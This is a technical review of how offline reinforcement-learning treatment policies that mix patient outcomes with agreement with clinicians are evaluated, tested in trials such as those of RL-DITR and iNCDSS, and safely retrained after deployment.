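If training rewarded agreement with clinicians, high agreement afterwards shows that training worked, but it is not separate evidence that the advice is good. Behaviour cloning will often score about as well on agreement.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* uses agreement with clinicians in the last few steps of a stay as a measure of policy quality. The rationale is that a survivor's final treatments probably stabilised the patient, and that clinicians treating a dying patient were responding to a crisis. Matching the clinicians therefore counts as success whether the patient lived or died, even though the final treatments before a death may have contributed to it. The algorithm also penalises decisions far from the recorded ones, so it was indirectly trained to agree with clinicians.

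### Plots of dose against outcome

Many studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality is usually lowest where the difference is zero, which seems to favour the policy. The evaluation of RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system later used with patients, included a plot of this kind.

Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for random treatment and no treatment, partly because of how studies divide doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level but the top one is close to zero on the plot's scale. Unless the policy recommends the top level, the difference between the recommended and received doses is practically the dose received. The plot then shows that patients on high doses die more often, which happens because they are sicker.

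The same problem affects studies that compare patients whose care matched the advice with those whose care did not. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which describes a system for choosing herbal prescriptions, warns that patients whose care matched the advice may have been better managed in other ways.

### Scoring a policy with its own reward

A policy usually scores well on the reward used to train it. Testing it on new patients reduces the part of that score that comes from chance, but doesn't reveal a flaw in the reward. For example, a policy that lowers SOFA by withholding vasopressors will score well on SOFA in any hospital.

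If the reward includes agreement with clinicians, the total can rise while outcomes get worse. With equal weights, a policy that scores 0.70 on outcomes and 0.60 on agreement gets a total of 0.65, while one that scores 0.66 on outcomes and 0.72 on agreement gets 0.69.

Taking a policy's value directly from the model used to train it is worse, because the policy chose treatments for their high values in that model, which inflates the estimate. Converting the inflated value into a death rate, as SRL-RNN's developers did, makes the error harder to see. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured the inflation using records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The policy chose among six drug strategies. Over about 450 training runs, the values taken directly from the model were 5 to 131 times as large as estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

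Fitted Q-evaluation did not remove every problem. Rhee's reward was based on disability three months after the stroke, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). This outcome depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict it from admission data alone and subtracted the prediction from the reward:

| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
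|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability minus its predicted level | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and deterioration, each minus its predicted level | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

Subtracting a number that depends only on admission data lowers the true value of every policy by the same amount, so a sound estimate of the gain should barely change. But three-quarters of the largest gain disappeared, which suggests that it came from differences between patients rather than better treatment. With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The gains were tiny in any case. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

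A common sensitivity check, the *E-value*, had rated the 0.0101 result as robust. It measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny gain can pass if the estimate is precise. Importance weighting did not provide a useful second estimate, because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. It was this small, even with only two decisions per patient, because clinicians rarely chose some of the six strategies.

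### Testing the estimators on policies that ignore the patient

An estimator that ranks a random policy above experienced clinicians is probably wrong. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used this idea to argue that reinforcement learning for treatment needs a critical reassessment. They compared ten sepsis policies from MIMIC-III:

- five naive policies that ignore the patient's condition, such as always giving the highest dose of both drugs
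- a supervised model, which is a form of behaviour cloning
- four policies from standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms

The researchers applied nine measures to the full test set and 12 subgroups, under three rewards and with five random starts, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. One reward was +100 if the patient survived the hospital stay and −100 if the patient died. Another combined SOFA and lactate with a final reward of ±15. The third used NEWS2, a bedside warning score based on vital signs, with an extra penalty for death.

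These are some results for the NEWS2 reward, where higher values are better and clinicians' actual average was −4.39. The last column is an F1 score, which measures how well the policy's choices match clinicians' on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Match with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.19 |
| Neither drug | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.19 |
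| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Supervised model | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| Deep Q-network (no agreement term) | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning (lowers the values of unusual treatments) | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.32 |

Importance sampling ranked random treatment above the clinicians' treatment. Another naive policy had the best score of all ten policies, −3.78. The doubly robust estimator ranked giving everyone the highest dose above the supervised model. It also gave the supervised model a score of −0.36, although that model was trained to imitate clinicians and should score near their −4.39. The deep Q-network's good scores therefore mean little, especially since it hardly ever chose the same treatment as clinicians.

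The ranking also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network came out best most often under the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did under the survival reward. Under the SOFA reward, the supervised model beat all four reinforcement learning policies.

Luo and colleagues traced part of the instability to the estimated clinician policy. Its errors were largest for treatments to which it assigned low probabilities, which produce the largest weights. A standard method of correcting the probabilities made the problem worse by pushing more of them towards 0 and 1. The value models made their largest errors on high values when the reward had a large final component for survival or death.

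Conservative Q-learning did better in one subgroup, patients whose risk fell quickly but with large swings, where it scored −1.90, compared with −3.01 for the supervised model and −3.41 for clinicians. But these patients were grouped by how fast they recovered, which nobody knows yet when choosing the treatment. With 12 subgroups and many policies, some good results will also occur by chance.

*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, presents the same sepsis comparison, with standardised rewards and the same supervised and naive baselines. It also tests algorithms on simulated patients, where their true performance is known. In the original version of a diabetes simulator, the best algorithm scored 171. When the simulated patients varied in how they responded to insulin, that algorithm scored −152 and no algorithm did better than −145.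 The best naive policy scored −183. A value model fitted to one group of patients can likewise be wrong about another.

### A policy that defers in most states

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (published in 2025) made ease of evaluation a condition for choosing a policy. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid from the body, and the system decides each day whether a hospital patient on oxygen should get one. The researchers used 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 for development and 6,805 from 2019 for the final test. They chose the policy as follows:

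1. Split the development data at random into training and validation sets, in ten different ways.
2. Train policies with many settings on each split, including different ways of grouping patients into states.
3. In states where the choice seems to make little difference, have the policy follow the clinicians.
4. Require an effective sample size of at least 10% of the validation set, and choose the settings with the best estimated value across the splits.
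5. Retrain with those settings on all the development data, then evaluate on the 2019 patients.

The final policy covered 60 states. It deferred to clinicians in 36, recommended their majority choice in 22 and recommended something else in 2. In those two states it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians gave only about a third of the time.

| | All test stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
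|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Mortality under clinicians | 6.22% | 3.80% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.70% | 2.22% |
| Decrease in percentage points | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| 95% interval for the decrease | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

The right-hand column is more informative. A decrease of 1.58 points in 2,152 stays is equivalent to 0.50 points over all 6,805, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the two states. The effective sample size of 3,168 is large mainly because the policy does what clinicians did for most patients, so it is less reassuring than it looks. For the overall decrease, the paper reports a p-value of 0.03 from a one-sided test, although the 95% interval just includes zero.

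Confounding could explain some of the benefit. Patients in the two states tended to have mild kidney impairment, which the researchers suggest made clinicians hesitant to give diuretics. In one of these states, blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, averaged 35.6 with a standard deviation of 25.2, so kidney function varied widely among its patients. If clinicians withheld diuretics from the patients with the worst kidney function, the treated patients would do better even if the drug had no effect.

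The study's results also depended heavily on its safeguards. Without deferral, no policy reached the 10% threshold. With deferral but only one data split and one way of grouping patients, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46%, higher than the clinicians'. Gottesman and colleagues found similar sensitivity in sepsis. When they regrouped patients from a new random start, only 26% of the recommended treatments stayed the same.

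The researchers call their evaluation a preliminary step before prospective studies. Based on their result, a trial could test whether older patients with excess fluid and mild kidney impairment should get diuretics more often.

### Agreement, value and safety side by side

A single score hides the trade between following clinicians and departing from them. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports agreement, value and safety separately for an algorithm with and without its penalty on unusual decisions. With the penalty, overall agreement fell by about 4.5 points, and these measures changed too:

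| Category | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Average probability given to the clinician's treatment | 0.574 | 0.568 |
| Value | Average value of the policy's choice minus the clinician's | −0.0169 | 0.0138 |
| Safety | Deviation in fluid dose | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Safety | Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |

This layout shows that the higher value came with less agreement with clinicians and larger departures from their doses. The measures are too closely tied to the training to support the paper's interpretation of the change as active improvement on clinicians' treatment. Each algorithm's value difference is calculated with its own value model. A policy that always chose the treatment with the highest value in its own model could never score below zero, however bad the treatment was. The two models also learned from different rewards,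 so −0.0169 and 0.0138 are not on a common scale.

Both safety measures compare the policy with clinicians, so they also measure agreement. A policy that copied a clinician's contraindicated prescription would score perfectly on them. A count of rule violations would add information about safety that agreement can't provide, and an estimate of survival, reported with its effective sample size, would add such information about the policy's value.

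### What a study should report

Rhee proposes six checks for offline reinforcement learning in medicine, including fitted Q-evaluation, an effective sample size of at least 10% and a test with predicted prognosis removed from the reward. By Rhee's count, three highly cited studies, among them the AI Clinician, reported none of the six. For a system that mixes outcomes with agreement, a reviewer should look for at least the following:

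- **Each part of the reward separately**, for the policy and for clinicians, along with the mixing weight. Otherwise, a gain in agreement can pass for a gain in health.
- **A behaviour-cloning baseline** that uses the same data and the same kind of network. If it does as well as the full system, the outcome term has added nothing that the study can detect. A random or no-treatment policy is also worth including, as a test of the estimator.
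- **The effective sample size**, both for all patients and for those whose treatment would change, with an interval for the difference from clinicians.
- **Results on an outcome that training did not use.** A policy trained on SOFA and lactate, for example, should also have an estimate for 90-day survival.
- **A clinical review of the largest disagreements**, by specialists who can read the full notes and don't know which treatment the system recommended. In the AI Clinician replication, only the notes revealed the fluid in the patient's lungs.

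## Trials with patients and retraining after deployment

A study with patients is needed to establish how they fare when clinicians receive and act on a system's advice, because estimates from past records can't settle this. Most of the systems described so far have never had such a study. RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, is an exception. Its developers trained it on both outcomes and doctors' doses, then tested it in stages that ended with a small trial.

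### How RL-DITR combines the two signals

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 treatment days at two Shanghai hospitals between 2013 and 2021. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. Training had two stages:

1. A *patient model* learns to predict a patient's next state and glucose level after each insulin dose.
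2. A policy learns to choose a dose between 1 and 40 units, using both the hospital records and simulated patients from the patient model.

Each glucose reading gets a reward between −1 and 1. Readings below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) score −1. Above that, the reward follows a standard risk formula that peaks at about 112 mg/dL, falls to about 0 at 180 and reaches −1 near 219. (The paper prints the formula with a misplaced bracket, which would give every reading −1.) Because the reward can't go below −1, a mildly low reading of 65 gets the same score as one of 30, a level that can cause a coma. Time in range has the same weakness when used as a proxy.

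The policy's training makes this total as small as possible:

L = L₁ + ε₁ · L₂ + ε₂ · L₃

- L₁ = −Σ Rₜ · log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the recorded doses aₜ. Rₜ is the discounted reward from that step onwards, so training raises the probability of doses that good glucose readings followed.
- L₂ has the same form but uses doses that the policy tries on simulated patients.
- L₃ measures the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's. This is the agreement term.

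The paper gives a single value of 1.0 for ε, which presumably applies to both weights. Equal weights would not give outcomes and agreement equal influence, because Rₜ can approach 10 over a long stay with a discount of 0.9, while the size of L₃ depends on how far apart the doses are. L₁ is also partly an agreement term, because it can only raise the probability of doses that doctors gave.

Wang and colleagues say they replaced R with a learned value of the patient's state to keep training stable. If this was a direct substitution, L₁ would train the model to copy doctors most closely for patients who were already likely to do well, whether or not the dose helped.

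The system uses outcomes again when it gives advice. It plans a day ahead, keeps the ten most promising dose sequences that the policy proposes, and recommends the one with the highest predicted reward. The balance between patient outcomes and agreement with clinicians therefore depends on this search as well as on ε.

### From test records to 16 patients

On test records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average, and by 1.20 units on an external dataset. These figures show that the system learned to dose like the doctors, but not whether its doses were better. The simulated patients were also fairly rough, since the patient model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range.

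Next, Wang and colleagues compared the system with 15 doctors on 226 insulin doses for 40 patients. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, agreed on a reference dose for each decision. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. In blinded ratings of effectiveness and safety, the specialists also ranked the system above the intermediate doctors and slightly below the senior ones.

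This is better evidence than matching whatever dose a patient received, because the reference came from experts. But it still measures agreement, and no patient received the doses. The specialists also worked at one of the two hospitals that supplied the training records, so some of the agreement may reflect local habits.

In 40 cases from a third hospital, the specialists compared the system's plan with the treating doctor's and preferred the system's 64.2% of the time. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, the figure was 65.8%. The outcome term may not be the reason for this preference, because a system trained only to imitate doctors can also beat individual doctors by averaging out their separate mistakes.

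The system then went into the hospital's software, and doctors reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted more of the plans in a repeat review (77.5%) than they had in the first. The increase suggests growing trust, but it isn't evidence that the advice had improved.

Finally, 16 patients received the system's doses for five days. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose, though with only 16 patients the true rate could be as high as 17%.

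The trial had no control group, and the patients had come into hospital specifically to get their glucose under control. They ate standard meals and had their insulin adjusted every day, so most would probably have improved under any competent doctor. To decide how many patients they needed, the researchers assumed from earlier data that mean glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and that doctors' adjustments would lower it by 2.5 mmol/L, which is how much it fell under the system.

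None of the stages with doctors or patients tested a version of RL-DITR trained with a different weight or by imitation alone. The results make it plausible that a mixed system can dose insulin safely under supervision, but they don't show what each term contributed.

### A randomised trial of an imitator

The same hospital group also developed iNCDSS, which has had a randomised trial. iNCDSS learned only from doctors' doses, so the trial is not evidence for the mixture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, trained it on 38,406 insulin doses from 3,275 patients with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. On test records, its doses differed from the doctors' by 6.9% on average. The trial's *Study protocol* describes the system as intended to "mimic" how senior doctors adjust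 insulin. This is behaviour cloning, with glucose readings used only as inputs.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin doses from either the AI system iNCDSS or senior doctors. A sensor measured the share of time each patient's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

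| | iNCDSS | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 74 |
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Time in range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the system than with the doctors, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the doctors if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The largest loss in the interval is about 39 minutes a day, so the system met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it was better than the doctors.

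Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the result almost entirely reflects the system's own doses. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but the trial lasted only five days and excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

A system that imitates senior doctors well should perform about as well as they do, and this one did. That could be valuable in a ward without a diabetes specialist. A system that learns from both patient outcomes and agreement with clinicians has to do better than imitation to justify the extra risk of learning from confounded outcomes.

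### What a trial of the mixture would need

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the seven randomised trials of AI in insulin treatment found in a search up to July 2026, including the iNCDSS trial. The control groups received doctors' dosing, usual care, a standard dose calculator or a different control algorithm. No trial compared two reward mixtures, or a reward mixture with imitation of clinicians. The review covers only insulin, but that is where the mixed approach has come closest to a proper test.

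One of the seven trials shows why usual care is a poor comparison for testing a mixed reward. A voice assistant adjusted patients' insulin at home by following ordinary guideline rules, with no learned reward. It brought glucose under control in 81.3% of patients, compared with 25.0% under standard care, probably because it changed the dose 7.3 times on average, while standard care changed it 1.6 times. If a system trained on a mixed reward had produced this result, its developers might have credited the reward. Both groups in a trial of the mixed reward should therefore have their doses reviewed equally often.

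The cleanest design would compare two versions of one system that differ only in the mixing weight, one of them trained by pure imitation. If patients varied as much as in the iNCDSS trial, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in time in range with 80% power would take about 480 patients per group.

But the two versions will often give the same advice. If they differ for only one patient in five, the average benefit falls to 0.6 points, and each group needs about 12,000 patients. A more efficient trial would run both versions on every patient and randomise only those for whom the advice differs. It would need about 4,800 patients in total to find 960 to randomise.

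### An order of testing

A hospital can find many faults at lower risk before a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends silent validation first, then clinician-facing support, controlled assessment and randomised trials. For a system whose reward combines patient outcomes with clinician agreement, a separate review of disagreements is worth adding after the silent stage.

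| Stage | What it can show about the mixture | Signals to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How often each weight departs from clinicians or proposes a forbidden treatment | A forbidden treatment gets past the hard rules, inputs are missing or out of date, or agreement is far below its level in the test records |
| Review of disagreements | Whether the departures look defensible | Reviewers find dangerous advice, especially several times in similar patients |
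| Supervised use | Whether clinicians follow the departures, and any early harm | A patient comes to serious harm after following the advice, or clinicians accept advice that reviewers would reject |
| Randomised comparison | Whether the mixture improves outcomes compared with imitation | Harm in any group passes a limit set in advance |

In **silent running**, the system makes recommendations from live records, but nobody treating the patient sees them. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent test of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Most performed several percentage points worse than on past records, partly because some data that seemed to be available in the research database didn't arrive in time in practice. The paper recommends basing the decision to go ahead on silent results. A designer can also use this stage to try several mixing weights on the same patients at no risk. Silent running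 can't show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed the system's advice.

Reviewers of disagreements between the system and clinicians, again blinded to the source of each treatment, can recognise a clear mistake. But as Festor and colleagues point out, good advice that goes beyond current practice may look as odd to a clinician as harmful advice. Sorting the disagreements into dangerous, defensible and uncertain therefore helps. If reviewers reject everything unusual, the hospital will end up with a system that does little more than imitate clinicians, whatever its mixing weight.

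**In supervised use**, a clinician approves each treatment. The iNCDSS protocol recorded every acceptance, rejection and change of dose. If a patient's glucose fell below 3.0 mmol/L or rose above 20.0, two senior doctors independent of both groups reviewed the system's dose. If they disagreed, the patient left the study and doctors took over the dosing. Patients who fell into a coma or developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, left the study at once.

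This procedure sensibly separates a bad outcome from bad advice, since glucose can fall too low after a reasonable dose. But the reviewers judge each dose by whether they would have chosen it, so they would miss a mistake that the system shares with doctors. A hospital should also stop if harm becomes more frequent than expected, even when every dose looks reasonable.

In the randomised comparison, a doctor who sees the system's advice for one patient may apply the same idea to later patients, including those in the control group. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest randomising whole units, hospitals or teams, which reduces this problem. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

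A model can appear to be failing because it is helping patients. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of septic shock. If doctors respond to the warning and prevent the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, keeping a plan for returning to the previous version, and retraining only after finding out what went wrong.

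### When the system learns from its own advice

A hospital will eventually want to retrain its system, because drugs, guidelines and patients change. If doctors have followed nearly all of the system's advice, as they did in both insulin trials, the hospital's recent records will mostly contain the system's own choices. When the system is retrained on those records, the agreement term rewards it for repeating its earlier advice.

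An invented example shows the harm this can do. Without advice, doctors give drug A to 70% of similar patients and drug B to 30%. Drug A has a benefit of 0.60. The old records overrate drug B at 0.75, when its true benefit is 0.50. With a mixing weight of 0.2, the scores are:

- A: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62
- B: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66

The system recommends B. Doctors follow the advice for 90% of patients and choose as before for the rest, so B's share of new prescriptions rises to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 93%. Later, better outcome data correct B's estimated benefit to 0.50, and the hospital retrains the system. Its advice now depends on which decisions go into the agreement term:

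| Decisions used for agreement | Share for A | Share for B | Score for A | Score for B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.46 | A |
| All new records | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.59 | B |
| New records, without followed advice | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | A |

Even with all the new records, the system keeps recommending the worse drug, although the outcome term now favors the better one. The agreement term keeps the system from correcting its earlier error, and giving that term more weight after deployment would make the problem worse. In this example, any agreement weight between about 0.10 and 0.27 leads the system to choose B at first and then keep choosing it.

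The outcome data get worse too. Of 1,000 new patients, only 70 get drug A, and in every case the doctor rejected the advice. If those doctors saw something unusual in their patients, the comparison between the drugs has a new source of confounding.

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from models that predict risk, not from systems that recommend treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of transplant patients with lung failure. Doctors therefore don't offer them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. More of them die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival.

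I.M. Matters (2023) reports on a simulation study that tested several ways hospitals might introduce and retrain such models. In every scenario, models trained on the resulting data performed worse than the original. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that models updated continually in small steps were more vulnerable to this kind of feedback than models retrained on all the data. They also found that the effect was much weaker when clinicians were sceptical of the predictions, so a 98.9% adoption rate is a reason for more care when retraining.

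### Keeping the agreement data independent

This kind of loop occurs when the system's decisions affect the data used to retrain it (*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, 2023). The agreement term therefore requires clinicians' decisions that the system did not influence, which a hospital can get in several ways.

**A hospital can log the clinician's choice before showing the advice.** The clinician enters a treatment, sees the recommendation, and then confirms or changes the order. The first entry goes into the agreement data. In the example, this would restore the 70% and 30% shares. The extra step takes time, so a hospital might ask for it in a random sample of cases. The first entries also become less reliable over the years. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) raises the concern that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice may absorb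 its biases into their own judgement.

If the hospital withholds the system's advice for a random 100 of every 1,000 patients, it can estimate to within about 9 percentage points what share of doctors prefer drug A. It can also keep comparing outcomes with and without the advice. The unassisted group's records must stay separate, because if they were mixed with the other 900 patients' records, drug B would still have a share of 87%. Whole wards or hospitals that don't use the system are an even better comparison group, since their doctors have had less chance to be influenced by its advice.

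**Excluding followed advice from the agreement data** is the simplest remedy, but done carelessly it creates the opposite error. In the example, removing every prescription that matched the advice leaves 70 patients on drug A and none on drug B, although 30 doctors would have chosen B on their own. The system then learns that doctors never use B. That happens to give the right answer here, but if B's benefit were 0.75, A would still score higher, 0.68 to 0.60, and the system would stop recommending the better drug. It is safer to exclude every decision a doctor made after seeing the advice, whether or not the doctor followed it.

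All of this requires the hospital to record whether the doctor saw the advice, when, and from which version of the system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends recording the source of each label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits when clinical models are trained on AI-generated labels. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes the system may have influenced could help. This also has a drawback, because the remaining patients may differ from those removed.

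A hospital could also keep using the agreement data from before deployment. This breaks the loop completely, but the system would favour increasingly outdated practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a learning system has no earlier data from which to learn about a sudden change, such as a drug safety alert. The hospital should add such an alert to the hard rules without waiting for new prescriptions to change the agreement term.
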